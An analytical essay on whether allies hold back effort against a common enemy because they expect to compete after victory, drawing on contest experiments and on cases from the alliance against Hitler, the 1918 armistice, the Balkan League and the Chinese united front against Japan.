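In Ke and colleagues' experiments, players could not refuse an ally. *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2013) compared imposed alliances with voluntary ones in a similar three-player contest for 450 tokens. In the voluntary version, two players each said whether they wanted to ally or fight alone, and if they disagreed, whether they allied was determined at random.

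Voluntary allies spent significantly more against the opponent than allies who had been assigned to each other. Herbst and colleagues suggest that choosing a partner may strengthen the feeling of belonging to a group, and that each ally also learns something about the other from the choice. Experiments with imposed partners may therefore understate how hard willing allies fight. Britain and the Soviet Union had little choice of ally in 1941, so the results for imposed partners may be closer to their case.

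Players who tended to spend heavily preferred to fight alone. When Herbst and colleagues put them in an alliance anyway, they spent even more and their partners spent less. An alliance that depends on volunteers may therefore lose some of its strongest potential members before anyone considers how to divide the spoils.

Ke (2013), in *Fight Alone or Together?*, removed both free-riding and the hold-up problem to isolate the effect of being in an alliance. Her 216 participants played in groups of three, either as individuals or with two allied against the third. If they won, some allies divided the prize in proportion to what each had spent. For others, a wheel picked one ally to take everything, with the odds set by their spending. A player who cared only about expected winnings would spend 100 tokens in every version.

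Allies who would divide the prize spent significantly less than people who fought alone. Allies competing to take all of it spent about as much as people who fought alone, and their effort against the enemy also improved their odds against their partner. This fits the argument that rivalry weakens an alliance less, or not at all, if allies can use the same effort against the enemy and against each other. In *Brothers in Arms*, by contrast, tokens spent on the enemy gave no advantage in the second contest.

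The lone players in Ke's experiment often cut their spending sharply or gave up, and the effect was stronger among women. Ke attributes this to a need to belong, which puts a person facing a group at a psychological disadvantage. An AI system has no obvious reason to share that need, and a government might not either, so having allies may bring this benefit only against individual people.

### From students to states

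When stakes are small, players may value beating someone more than the tokens they spend to do it. Players in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* earned an average of €25 for about an hour and a half, and the least successful left with €4. In *Brothers in Arms*, doubling the prize from €10 to €20 (900 tokens) roughly doubled what players spent, which shows that they took the money seriously. But their response to such a small increase is weak evidence about wars or the control of a new technology.

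As in the model, no player's survival was at stake, and an ally that lost to the opponent went on to the next round. The results therefore apply most directly to alliances whose members gain little from winning except the spoils, such as parties that team up to win an election or firms that join forces in a patent race. They cannot show whether allies would still hold back if defeat meant occupation or death.

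In another respect, the experiments may understate the problem. Each ally could spend up to 250 tokens on the internal fight no matter how much it had spent against the opponent, so it had no reason to keep a reserve, as a government at war might. The results are therefore evidence only about the hold-up problem.

The players were also anonymous, could not talk to each other, and changed partners every round, so breaking a promise did not damage anyone's reputation. Governments deal with each other for decades, and a leader who breaks a public pledge may face consequences at home as well as abroad. Laboratory results probably understate how strong promises between states are. Ke and colleagues note that political scientists disagree about whether real non-aggression treaties work.

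Governments also make decisions in groups. In earlier experiments that Ke describes, Sheremeta and Zhang found that groups who talked and decided together spent much less on a contest than individuals did. Abbink and colleagues found that groups spent much more when their members could punish each other. How much an alliance holds back may therefore depend heavily on how its members make decisions and whether they can penalise a partner who does too little. This makes the Munich results a poor guide to the size of any effect between states.

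## How did expected rivalry shape the alliance against Hitler?

Two of the three governments allied against Hitler were fighting for survival. The leaders of all three left letters, minutes and cables, so historians can compare what each ally held back with the reasons it gave at the time. Historians still disagree about motives, partly because a government that wants to weaken a future competitor rarely puts that in writing.

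Stalin suspected British motives early in the alliance. On 30 August 1941, ten weeks after the German invasion, he cabled Ivan Maisky, his ambassador in London, to ask what the British wanted. "I think they want us to weaken," he wrote (Reynolds 2023, *Maisky between Churchill and Stalin*). This was a guess, made when German troops had nearly surrounded Kiev and Leningrad, but for years afterward the postponement of the second front gave him reason to believe it.

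### The second front

In September 1941 Stalin asked Churchill for a landing that would draw 30 to 40 German divisions away from the east. The whole British army did not have that many combat-ready troops. In May 1942 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, took a similar request to Washington. The interpreter, Cross, recorded in *Memorandum of Conference Held at the White House* that Molotov warned the Red Army might not hold without a landing. Roosevelt asked General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, whether they could tell Stalin that they were preparing a second front. Marshall said yes, and Roosevelt authorised Molotov to say that the president expected one that year. Marshall was less comfortable with a public promise and objected to the date in the draft communiqué, according to *Molotov visits Washington*. The published text, on ibiblio, still referred to a second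 front in Europe in 1942.

Stalin wanted his treaty with Britain to recognise the Soviet borders of June 1941, which included land he had gained through his pact with Hitler. In spring 1942 he settled for a treaty that did not mention territory. Reynolds thinks he gave way because he believed Roosevelt would push Churchill into an early invasion of France. If so, Stalin dropped a claim on the spoils in return for help against Germany, and the early invasion did not come. In a memo to Molotov that June, Churchill made "no promise in the matter", and in August he flew to Moscow to tell Stalin that the Allies would land in North Africa instead. In May 1943 he and Roosevelt postponed the invasion of France again, to the following spring. Stalin replied, in a telegram among the *Roosevelt Papers*, that his government could not agree to a decision made without it. The Allies landed in Normandy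 on 6 June 1944.

Soviet diplomats thought the delay in opening a second front was deliberate. Pechatnov (2024), in *Exploring Lessons from Soviet Diplomacy and Western Allied Cooperation during the Second World War*, quotes a cable of July 1942 in which Maisky attributed it to the Allies' fear of the German army and their wish for Germany and the Soviet Union to exhaust each other. A week later Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that the Americans and British wanted his country too weak to assert itself when peace was made. If he was right, expected rivalry after victory was a reason for the delay. But Litvinov was inferring their motive, and Pechatnov, who argues the Soviet side of the case and has worked in British and American archives, quotes no Western planner who gave it as a reason.

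He does quote an American military forecast from the summer of 1942 that points the other way. If the Red Army collapsed, the forecasters expected Germany to become almost unbeatable, the British Empire to break up and the United States to retreat to the Western Hemisphere. People who believed this had good reason to keep the Soviet Union fighting. In theory they could have wanted it weakened without being defeated, but nobody could have aimed for that precisely while the Germans were advancing on Stalingrad.

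Shortages explain most of the delay in 1942. Roosevelt told Molotov that his main difficulty was ocean transport, and that each convoy to Murmansk had become a major naval operation. Axis submarines sank about six million tons of shipping that year. When some 6,000 troops, mostly Canadian, raided the French port of Dieppe in August, the Germans killed, wounded or captured more than half of them within a day. Roosevelt had suggested to Molotov that a landing might end in another Dunkirk, with 100,000 to 120,000 men lost. Hastings points out in *Big Man to Uncle Joe*, his review of the Big Three's wartime letters, that nearly all of them would have been British, and he thinks such a landing would most probably have failed.

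Shortages are a weaker excuse for the failure to invade France in 1943. By then the British and Americans had chosen to commit their troops and landing craft to the Mediterranean, and the historian John Grigg later argued that an invasion that year would have been feasible. In February 1943 Churchill told Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, that it was "an awful thing" that no British or American soldier would be killing Germans or Italians that spring while the Russians were fighting 185 divisions. After the war he wrote privately of his satisfaction that the Allies had won with far fewer British and American deaths than in the First World War. Leaving so much of the fighting to the Soviets was free-riding, and it would have tempted the British government even if it had trusted Stalin completely.

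Hastings offers the best argument that the post-war future mattered too. He writes that Britain could only have justified a costly diversionary landing by some hope of Soviet gratitude and cooperation after the war, and that the government knew it could expect neither. On this account, expected rivalry removed a reason to make the landing. But Hastings is explaining what would have made the sacrifice worthwhile, and he doesn't quote a minister who refused it on those grounds. Fear of another Dunkirk would have been enough reason to refuse.

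Rivalry also gave the Western Allies a reason to hurry. The American historian Mark Stoler, whose work Folly (2006) reviews in *Friends – of a Kind*, found that in the summer of 1943 both Western governments briefly feared that the Soviet Union would dominate Europe if it kept fighting. Preventing this required armies on the continent. At the Quebec conference that August, Roosevelt told his military chiefs that he wanted Western troops ready to reach Berlin as soon as the Russians did. An army that invades France fights the enemy and occupies territory at the same time, so expected competition can increase an ally's effort, as in Niou and Zeigler's model.

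### The air force that Stalin refused

The Soviet Union provides the clearest record of an ally turning down help because of what might follow victory. In August 1942, with German troops approaching the Soviet oilfields, Churchill offered to send an air force to the Caucasus, with 14 British squadrons, an American heavy bomber group and at least 50 transport planes, all under Soviet strategic command. ibiblio's *British and American Plans and Soviet Expectations*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, covers the negotiations until they failed in December.

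Stalin showed interest at first, but when an Allied mission reached Moscow in November, Soviet officers asked for the planes without the force. They pointed out that a foreign force would use up supplies meant for the Red Army, that it could fight in only one region, and that its men would struggle to adapt to Soviet facilities. According to the American general on the mission, they also made it "quite clear" that Moscow did not want Allied soldiers mixing with its own, and that the Allied presence might give the Allies a future hold on or near the oil.

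Churchill also had political aims, and described the force to Roosevelt as "the advance shield of all our interests" in Iran. Marshall had opposed sending American combat units from the start because he needed them elsewhere. So rivalry was one of several reasons for the failure, but the only one that practical concessions could not have resolved. The two sides still could not agree after the Soviets offered to take the crews along with the planes and Roosevelt offered to drop the single Allied commander.

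The military loss was small. The force could not have started operations before January 1943, and on 20 December Stalin wrote that the crisis in the Caucasus had passed. At normal strength, the force would have had roughly 300 planes, about 2% of the number the United States sent to the Soviet Union during the war.

### Fear of a separate peace

In January 1943, at Casablanca, Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender. A common explanation is that he wanted to reassure Stalin, who still had no second front, that the West would not make its own deal with Germany. The timing may have had more to do with American politics. Robert Sherwood, a speechwriter for Roosevelt, attributed it to the uproar over the Americans' North African deal with Admiral Darlan, a leader of France's collaborationist government. Liberals feared a similar bargain with someone like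 Goering. The International Churchill Society (2015), which quotes Sherwood, adds that Stalin was still furious months later, so the announcement evidently did not satisfy him. Roosevelt also wanted to avoid a repeat of 1918, when many Germans came to believe that their army had never lost.

The announcement did not stop Western leaders from worrying about Stalin. In June 1943, after Stalin sent him a long list of complaints about the second front, Churchill (1943) telegraphed Archibald Clark Kerr, the British ambassador in Moscow, that the list raised "various questions in experienced minds" and asked him to keep a vigilant lookout. Churchill seems to have wondered whether Stalin was preparing an excuse to leave the war. Kerr (1943) replied that Churchill should consider how weak the British position looked to anyone living among the Russians. Rumours of contacts between Soviets and Germans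 in Stockholm circulated that year, and historians still disagree about whether Stalin authorised any.

In this episode nobody withheld any effort. If Stalin had made peace, Germany could have moved most of its army west, and a landing in France would have meant prohibitive losses. Fear of being left alone therefore made the Western leaders more careful with their ally. When Churchill had to suspend the Arctic convoys again that spring, he repeatedly told Maisky, "Anything but a break!" However, demanding surrender without stating any terms may have made some Germans fight longer, and Stalin himself questioned the wisdom of it at the Tehran conference.

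### The atomic secret

The United States and Britain quarrelled over the atomic bomb during the war. Stoler's *Special Relationship?* describes how closely the two countries worked together, pooling their intelligence, sharing radar and putting their forces in each theatre under one commander. Yet in January 1943 American officials sharply restricted what they told British scientists about the atomic project, suspecting that Britain wanted the knowledge for its industry after the war. The restriction lasted until August, when Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement at Quebec. Churchill accepted that the president would decide what commercial advantages Britain could have from the work. The two leaders also agreed to tell no third party about the project without each other's consent.

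Expected postwar competition interrupted wartime cooperation on the atomic bomb between the United States and Britain, the two allies who trusted each other most. Security was another reason, because American officials thought British controls were too loose. The interruption probably did little to delay the bomb, because it stopped the exchange for only some months of a project that took two more years (one American official had forecast three), and the Americans had most of the money and factories. No one can say exactly, though, how much the absent British scientists would have added.

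In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the atomic bomb project before the bomb was built, hoping to avoid an arms race. They refused at Hyde Park that September and agreed to have Bohr watched in case he leaked information to the Russians. According to Pechatnov, Roosevelt considered telling Stalin at Yalta, but Churchill was "shocked" by the idea and talked him out of it.

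Stoler treats the secrecy as a sign that both men had reservations about their Soviet ally. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge in 1942 he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis. He said this at the height of the Cold War, when such foresight reflected well on a general, but it fits how he ran the project. Another explanation is that telling more people increased the risk of a leak to Germany. That explains the early secrecy better than the decision at Hyde Park, which came when the end of the war in Europe was in sight.

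Keeping the atomic bomb project secret from Stalin barely hindered the war against Germany, which surrendered before the bomb was ready. Soviet physicists could have contributed little, since they had only a small programme and very little uranium. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so the secrecy mainly damaged trust. He later remarked to Andrei Gromyko, his ambassador in Washington, that Roosevelt could simply have told him about it at Yalta, since "we are allies after all."

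### The Warsaw rising

On 1 August 1944, as the Red Army approached Warsaw from the east, the Polish Home Army rose against the Germans in the city. This underground force was loyal to the Polish government in London, while Stalin was backing a rival committee of Polish communists. The Home Army's commanders wanted to free the capital themselves and receive the Red Army there as hosts. Expected rivalry therefore made them fight sooner and against worse odds than they otherwise might have.

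The Soviet advance stopped short of Warsaw. Roosevelt and Churchill asked to land supply planes on Soviet airfields, but Stalin refused. He told Churchill on 16 August that the Soviet command must dissociate itself from "the Warsaw adventure", and a week later he described the leaders of the uprising as criminals who wanted to seize power. In mid-September he finally allowed an American flight to land, but by then the Poles held so little of the city that most of the supplies fell into German hands. By the time the Home Army surrendered on 2 October, more than 150,000 civilians had died.

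Soviet historians attributed the halt to military necessity, and much evidence supports them. The Red Army had advanced several hundred kilometres in six weeks and outrun its supplies, and a German counterattack had badly damaged a Soviet tank army outside Warsaw. But in early August two of Stalin's marshals proposed attacking towards the city later that month, and he did not order the attack. Exhaustion among the troops also does not explain why Stalin refused to let another country's planes land and refuel at Soviet airfields. Allowing this would have been a very small burden, so the refusal is much better evidence of rivalry than the halt on the Vistula.

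Roosevelt was unwilling to press Stalin hard over the Warsaw rising. In late August he declined to join a stronger protest that Churchill proposed, because he did not want to endanger the wider war effort. The United States hoped for Soviet help against Japan, including air bases in Siberia. Pechatnov's comparison of how well the allies kept their obligations favours the Soviet Union, but it leaves out the rising.

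### Bern and the Elbe

In March 1945 Karl Wolff, an SS general in Italy, secretly met Allen Dulles, the head of American intelligence in Switzerland, to discuss surrendering the German forces there. The Western Allies told Moscow about the contact but refused to let Soviet officers take part in the preliminary talks. Stalin accused his allies of agreeing to easier terms for Germany in return for letting their troops advance east. He complained that the Germans had used the talks to move three divisions from Italy to the Soviet front. Roosevelt answered that the transfers had begun before the talks, and said that he bitterly resented Stalin's informers.

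The Americans had practical reasons for excluding Soviet officers from the meetings. They regarded the talks as a step towards a local military surrender, which any commander could accept on his own front, and they expected Soviet demands to ruin it. Even so, the meetings gave Stalin a reason to suspect the separate peace that the Allies had all pledged not to make. No such peace followed. The Germans in Italy signed their surrender on 29 April with a Soviet officer present, and it took effect less than a week before Germany as a whole surrendered.

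Meanwhile American troops were moving fast through western Germany. On 28 March General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander in the west, told Stalin that he would aim for Leipzig and Dresden rather than Berlin. Churchill protested because he wanted to meet the Russians as far east as possible. Eisenhower kept to his plan, and American forces that reached the Elbe on 11 April stopped there, about 100 kilometres from Berlin.

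The Americans held back from Berlin because they cared less about the contest after the war. General Omar Bradley guessed that taking the city would cause 100,000 casualties, which he considered a lot for a prestige objective. The Allies had already assigned the land around Berlin to the Soviet Union, so the Americans would have had to hand it over. Stalin took the competition more seriously. On 1 April he told Eisenhower that Berlin had lost its former strategic importance, and on the same day he met the two marshals who were to take it and set them racing each other to the city. The Soviet forces lost about 80,000 dead and missing in the battle. Rivalry increased the effort against Germany, but probably also wasted some of it.

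### The cut in Lend-Lease

Lend-Lease was the American programme that supplied allies with war material without immediate payment. On 11 May 1945, three days after Germany surrendered, President Harry Truman approved an order to cut supplies to the Soviet Union, except those meant for a future Soviet war against Japan. Officials applied it so strictly that they called back ships already at sea. Truman reversed the recall almost at once. When Hopkins visited Moscow at the end of the month, Stalin told him that the way the supplies were cut had been "unfortunate and even brutal".

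Some American officials wanted to use aid as leverage. Folly describes a long argument in which diplomats and military attachés urged Roosevelt to demand something in return for every shipment, while he insisted on unconditional aid. His death in April removed the main obstacle to their plan. But the law is enough to explain some kind of cut, since Congress had authorised the programme for the war and had just forbidden its use for post-war reconstruction. Truman also ended supplies to Britain with similar abruptness in August, once Japan had surrendered. Whatever the motive, the order came too late to affect the fight against Germany.

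An editor's note to a Soviet planning paper by Maisky (1944), *On the desirable foundations for the future of the world*, quotes a complaint that the economist John Maynard Keynes made in 1945 about American aid to Britain. Britain had spent all its financial reserves by April 1941. According to Keynes, the US Treasury then held for years that £250 million in reserves was as much as was good for the British, and that Lend-Lease should shrink whenever they looked likely to reach it. Officials defending Lend-Lease before Congress could reasonably say that it was for countries in need, but the limit also left Britain poorer and more dependent on American loans when the war ended.

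### Dividing the spoils while the war went on

For the first two years the allies mostly postponed deciding how to divide Europe. In March 1942 Stalin wrote to Churchill that he would leave the question of Soviet frontiers to the treaty negotiations, where the negotiators dropped it. The American government did not want to settle borders before a peace conference. The delay avoided a quarrel when it would have done the alliance the most harm, but it also meant that armies were deciding the borders in the meantime.

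When Italy's government began to negotiate a surrender in August 1943, Stalin asked for a commission of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union to take part in the decisions, in a message that the Office of the Historian published in *Roosevelt Papers* (1943). The British and Americans agreed to a commission but gave it little authority, since their troops were the ones in Italy and they worried about the strength of the Italian communists. Stalin used this precedent against them a year later, when the Red Army occupied Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary and the Western members of the control commissions there had little influence.

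The most durable arrangement was the division of Germany into occupation zones. A commission of the three powers in London drew the zones during 1944 and signed a protocol on them in September, before any of their armies held much German territory. The Soviet zone covered about 40% of the country and surrounded Berlin, which the powers would occupy jointly. When the fighting ended, American troops were in places more than 100 miles inside the Soviet zone. Churchill wanted to keep them there as a bargaining counter, but Truman withdrew them in July 1945, and the Soviets let Western garrisons into Berlin. The exchange was easier to honour because each side had something the other wanted.

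In Moscow in October 1944, Churchill proposed shares of influence in the Balkans on half a sheet of paper. The Soviet Union would have 90% in Romania and 75% in Bulgaria, Britain would have 90% in Greece, and they would split Yugoslavia and Hungary evenly. Molotov and Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, haggled over the figures for two days, although nobody had defined what a percentage of influence was. Stalin kept his side of the bargain on Greece. According to Hastings, he ordered his forces to give no active help to the Greek communists, whom British troops fought that winter.

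Poland was harder because both sides cared about it and the Red Army was already there. At Yalta, in February 1945, Stalin agreed to free elections and a broader Polish government, but the wording was loose enough for him to interpret as he liked. Hastings reports a widespread view that Roosevelt and Churchill gave Stalin a licence for his empire in Eastern Europe. Folly summarises Stoler as arguing that Roosevelt saw Yalta as part of a continuing process, meant to patch up political quarrels so that the alliance could finish the war. Roosevelt reportedly told his chief of staff that it was the best he could do for Poland at the time.

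Roosevelt also needed Stalin for the war against Japan. After a successful Japanese offensive in China in 1944, American planners could no longer rely on China to tie down the Japanese army on the mainland. In January 1944, Maisky had recommended that the Soviet Union let the British and Americans defeat Japan, then obtain southern Sakhalin and the Kuril Islands without fighting. Stalin had already promised to fight, apparently without telling Maisky. At Yalta he agreed to attack Japan within three months of Germany's defeat, in return for the same islands and concessions in China. The deal opened a new front when he attacked on time, though Hastings thinks Stalin would have joined the war anyway.

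### What rivalry cost the war effort

Most of these disputes were small compared with what the Allies put into the war. The United States sent the Soviet Union about 17 million tons of supplies, worth some $11 billion, including about 14,000 aircraft, 13,000 tanks and 400,000 trucks and jeeps. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that Allied aid added resources equal to about 5% of Soviet national output in 1942 and 10% in each of the next two years. Many early deliveries fell short of what the Allies had promised, mostly because of German attacks and because the Allies' own forces wanted the equipment. Stalin said at Yalta that victory would have been much harder without Lend-Lease.

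The Soviet Union's greatest contribution was in lives. According to figures Pechatnov cites, almost one in seven Soviet people died, compared with one in 127 in Britain and one in 320 in the United States. On D-Day Germany had fewer than 80 divisions in the west, while almost 200 Axis formations were fighting in the east. That summer Stalin kept his promise to launch a major offensive in support of the landing. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, later reminded Truman that the Soviets had kept their commitments in the big military matters.

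The losses traceable to expected rivalry were mostly small. An air force of 300 planes never flew in the Caucasus, the sharing of information about the atomic bomb was restricted for several months, and help never reached Warsaw, where the loss of life was terrible but the effect on the course of the war was limited. Poor coordination may have done more harm. In June 1944 Stalin suggested a joint military staff for the three powers, and American planners thought it would help in the final campaigns. Pechatnov found from their papers that the British chiefs of staff opposed it because it might claim authority over the staff they shared with the Americans. They wanted to protect Britain's privileged place beside the United States. Nobody has measured what a joint staff would have achieved, and the Red Army and the Western armies fought on fronts hundreds of miles apart until the last weeks.

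Only the delay in opening the second front could change the total harm from expected rivalry. The Soviet armed forces lost more than two million dead, missing and captured in 1943, so if distrust of Stalin caused even a month or two of the delay, the resulting losses were very large. But there is much stronger evidence that the delay came from shortages, fear of casualties and Churchill's preference for the Mediterranean. By the second half of 1943, the prospect of Soviet power was a reason to land sooner.

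Rivalry may have done the alliance so little harm partly because the allies did not expect it to be severe. In April 1944 the Foreign Office (1944) predicted that Russia would spend at least five years after the war rebuilding and would not threaten British interests in that time. In his plan, Maisky aimed for 30 to 50 years of peace, warned against complications with Britain and called for American and British help with reconstruction. Magadeev (2024), in *Ideas of Multipolarity in the Conceptual Frame of the Soviet Diplomacy*, studied the wartime papers of Maisky, Litvinov and other Soviet diplomats and concluded that most of their planning did not assume a coming Cold War. The diplomats wanted the great powers to cooperate while respecting each other's spheres of influence.

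Military men were often more pessimistic. In May 1944 a British official reported that Americans, especially officers, were saying that their huge army would be useful against the Russians. Two months later American strategists argued that the war would leave only two first-rank military powers, according to H-Net (2001), a review of Stoler's *Allies and Adversaries*. Yet the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded from their forecasts of British decline that the United States should avoid a conflict between the remaining powers. During the war the State Department delayed a volume of documents on the 1919 peace conference because the volume mentioned old plans for intervention against the Soviets.

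### How the alliance ended

The alliance broke down quickly after Germany lost. In the spring of 1945 Churchill ordered his planners to study a war against the Soviet Union, under the code name Operation Unthinkable, and Stalin learned of it from his agents. The communists rigged the Polish election in January 1947. That March Truman promised to support countries that resisted communist pressure, and in June 1948 Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin.

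Historians who agree on this sequence disagree about what caused it. Mary Glantz, whose book Folly also reviews, thinks that Roosevelt's policy of cooperation was realistic and that hostile officials undid it once they gained influence with Truman. Pechatnov blames the Western powers for never accepting the Soviet Union as an equal. Hastings cannot imagine a partnership with Stalin lasting beyond Hitler's defeat. Roberts, in *Ideology, calculation, and improvisation*, sees a contradiction in Soviet policy, since Stalin wanted both cooperation with the West and a Europe of communist-led "people's democracies". Documents can settle some of this, but Stoler recalls that Churchill admitted of his memoirs, "This is not history; this is my case," and much of the older argument rested on them.

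Pechatnov and Reynolds edited the leaders' wartime letters together but read the alliance differently. Pechatnov thinks that the failure to build permanent joint institutions during the war hastened the alliance's collapse. Reynolds, in *The Kremlin Letters*, calls it the most effective alliance in history, despite its explosive arguments over the second front, the convoys and Poland. Both judgements can be right, because Reynolds is describing how the allies beat Germany and Pechatnov is asking why they did not stay together. The allies' occupation zones outlasted the alliance and became two German states in 1949.

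## How often do winning coalitions fall out, and does it weaken them during the war?

Phillips and Wolford count 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815, and in 12 of them at least two members later fought each other. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States fell out after beating Hitler, but they never went to war with one another.

Those 12 are 46% of the coalitions, but the risk for any two allies is lower. A coalition counts among the 12 if even one pair of its members went to war, and a coalition of ten has 45 pairs. The winners of the First World War count because Italy and Japan, both on the winning side in 1918, went to war with Britain in the 1940s, even though Britain and the United States stayed at peace. The time between the victory and the later war also matters. Britain and Russia beat Napoleon together in 1815 and fought each other in the Crimea from 1854, but neither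 was holding back troops in 1815 for a war 39 years away.

### Why some winners stay together

In Phillips and Wolford's model, a shift of power among the winners can undermine a settlement, but a defeated enemy that is still strong can hold it together. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose two victors, A and B, are equally strong and share spoils that yield 100 a decade for four decades. If they fight, each side loses 20 and the winner takes all the spoils from then on. Both know that after the first decade A will be stronger and have a 70% chance of winning a war.

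If B attacks at once, it has an even chance of winning 400, so it expects 200 − 20 = 180. If it waits, A will later offer it no more than it could get by fighting from the weaker position, which is 30% of the remaining 300, less 20, or 70. Even if A let B have the whole 100 in the first decade, B would end up with only 170, so it does better to attack now. A would promise more for the later decades, but it could break the promise once it was stronger.

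Now suppose the defeated enemy still has an army and would retake a quarter of the spoils if A and B fought each other. Attacking at once is now worth only 130 to B, while waiting is worth up to 147.5 (100 in the first decade and 47.5 afterwards). A can therefore offer B a share of the first decade's spoils that B prefers to war.

Phillips and Wolford found the same pattern when they tested the model on the historical record. Shifts of power within a coalition were associated with a higher probability of war between its members, but only where the defeated side was not too powerful. Their data include only 12 broken coalitions, so the direction of this effect is easier to trust than any estimate of its size.

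Wolford's *The Politics of Military Coalitions* found, in a separate dataset, that coalitions whose members had similar foreign policy preferences usually kept cooperating longer after a victory than more diverse ones.

The political scientist James Davis disputes that winning coalitions usually fall out. In *Victims of Success*, he examined five great-power coalitions that won wars between 1814 and 1945 to see whether the allies quarrelled over the spoils or began to balance against each other, as standard balance-of-power theory predicts. Only the break-up of the alliance against Hitler fitted the theory, and he thinks even that had more to do with ideology than with relative strength.

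Davis disagrees with Phillips and Wolford less than it seems, because they ask different questions. Austria and Prussia took Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark in 1864 and were at war with each other two years later. Davis does not blame the spoils, since the two powers divided the duchies in 1865 and their real dispute was about who would unify Germany. But an ally that expects to fight its partner has reason to save its strength, whatever the war is about. Davis's finding that most of these coalitions stayed together for years is more relevant here, because it suggests that allies often had no early fight to prepare for.

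### What happens while the war is still on

All of this evidence covers what happens after the enemy is beaten, which is also the subject of Wolford's *The Problem of Shared Victory* (2017). Counting post-war quarrels does not measure how much effort allies held back during the war.

Davis quotes the French thinker Raymond Aron, who argued that each state wants to contribute to the victory, but "without weakening itself in relation to its allies". This holding back is very hard to measure, because nobody records the effort a state would have made if it had trusted its partners. Researchers can more easily see when a state leaves the war or starts to negotiate. In *Exiting the Coalition*, Weisiger (2016) studied when states abandon their partners during a war. Such data don't show when an ally stays in the war but fights below its strength.

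Min (2022), in *Speaking with one voice*, studied two centuries of wars between states and found that when coalition members negotiate with the enemy depends on how evenly they share the military burden and how the fighting is going. He compares a coalition to a group hunting a stag. Hunters who have surrounded the stag are likely to keep going, while those it has repeatedly injured may leave to look for rabbits. Once the stag is trapped, though, the hunters may race each other for the best meat. If he is right, allies are tempted to leave when the war is going badly and to compete with each other when it is going well.

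*The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* comes closest to measuring effort. It argues that a coalition's power is less than the sum of its members' power because partners free-ride and compete with each other, and it estimates a model of this from how international disputes escalated and ended. But the model assumes that both problems reduce effort, so it is not independent evidence that rivalry does. The argument also doesn't show how much power a coalition would lose if its partners competed but did not free-ride.

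### The armistice of 1918

At the end of the First World War, the allies may have stopped fighting early because one of them was growing too strong. In 1916 David Lloyd George, soon to be British prime minister, promised to fight to a knockout. When Germany asked for an armistice in October 1918, its army was retreating and out of reserves, and Allied generals had begun to plan a march on Berlin. Britain and France still accepted an armistice that left Germany unconquered.

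*The First World War ended with a whimper, not a bang* (Wolford, The Monkey Cage, 2018) gives one explanation for why Britain and France stopped fighting in November 1918 instead of invading Germany. They already depended on American money. If they invaded, they would depend on American soldiers too, and President Woodrow Wilson would have more say over the peace. His plans threatened their empires and the gains they hoped to make. By stopping when they did, they could still claim to have done most of the work of beating Germany.

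As an invented example, suppose an armistice now is worth 80 to the allies together and a complete victory next year is worth 100. If Britain and France can expect 70% of the benefits now but only 50% next year, the armistice gives them 56 and the complete victory 50. They do better to stop now, even before counting the people who would die in another year of war. The United States would get 24 from the armistice and 50 from the complete victory, so it has more reason to go on.

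Stevenson (2005), in *1918 revisited*, supports part of this account. He uses German, French and British records to explain the timing of the armistice, and on the Allied side he stresses the diplomatic tensions between Washington, London and Paris. But the Allies had other reasons to stop. Britain and France had lost more than two million soldiers between them, and the armistice required Germany to hand over much of its artillery and let Allied troops occupy the Rhineland. Many governments would have accepted those terms from a beaten enemy even if they had not feared an ally.

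If Wolford is right, Britain and France fought hard for four years, and rivalry affected only their decision to end the war. It affected that decision because they thought they could live with a defeated Germany. Wolford regards the change of government in Berlin as an imperfect guarantee, which they accepted partly because they were worried about America.

### The Balkan League

In 1912 Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro joined forces to drive the Ottoman Empire out of Europe. Bulgaria and Serbia had secretly agreed that March that Bulgaria would get most of Macedonia and that the Russian tsar would award a strip in the north-west. Bulgaria and Greece signed an alliance in May without agreeing on any border.

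The war began in October, and within seven weeks the Ottomans had lost almost all their European territory apart from a few besieged cities and the approaches to Constantinople. Expected rivalry affected where the allies sent their troops, though it did not slow them down. Crown Prince Constantine, who commanded the Greek army, wanted to advance north towards Monastir, but his prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, insisted on reaching Salonika before the Bulgarians. The Greeks took the city in November, a day before a Bulgarian division arrived. Meanwhile, the Ottomans defeated the division Constantine had left to cover his western flank.

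Bulgaria fought the hardest battles, against the main Ottoman army in Thrace, which left Serbia and Greece to occupy land in Macedonia that Bulgaria wanted. Serbia then asked for more than the treaty allowed, arguing that the great powers had denied it a coastline by creating Albania, that Bulgaria had not sent the troops it had promised to Macedonia, and that Serbian soldiers and siege guns had helped Bulgaria take Adrianople.

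In the spring of 1913 Serbia and Greece delayed signing the peace with the Ottomans, partly because Bulgaria, their ally, had to keep its army in Thrace until they did. They signed at the end of May, after the British foreign secretary lost patience with the delegates. Two days later Serbia and Greece made a secret alliance against Bulgaria, and at the end of June Bulgaria attacked them both.

In the second war, Romania invaded Bulgaria from the north, the Ottomans recaptured Adrianople, and by August Bulgaria had lost most of its claims in Macedonia. The League's collapse fits Phillips and Wolford's model, because the balance among the winners shifted as they occupied land, and the Ottomans were too weak to frighten them into staying together. But the Ottomans were still strong enough to take territory back once the winners fought each other.

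### Nationalists and Communists against Japan

The Chinese Nationalists under Chiang Kai-shek and the Communists under Mao Zedong had been fighting each other for ten years when Japan launched a full-scale invasion in July 1937. They agreed to resist it together, and the Communist forces formally became part of the national army. Both sides expected to resume their civil war after Japan was beaten.

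Early in the war this did not stop Chiang from committing his best forces. He sent his German-trained divisions into the battle for Shanghai, where the Chinese army suffered around 200,000 casualties in three months. The Nationalists did most of the conventional fighting throughout the war. The Communists had far fewer troops and mainly fought as guerrillas behind Japanese lines, which was sensible given their weapons and also let them recruit and organise in the countryside. By their own figures, their regular forces grew from fewer than 100,000 to about 500,000 by 1940.

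From 1939 the Nationalists kept an army, estimated at between about 200,000 and 500,000 men, around the Communist base in the north-west. This is a clear example of a reserve, because those soldiers were guarding against an ally. Joseph Stilwell, the American general who was Chiang's chief of staff, pressed him to use them against the Japanese.

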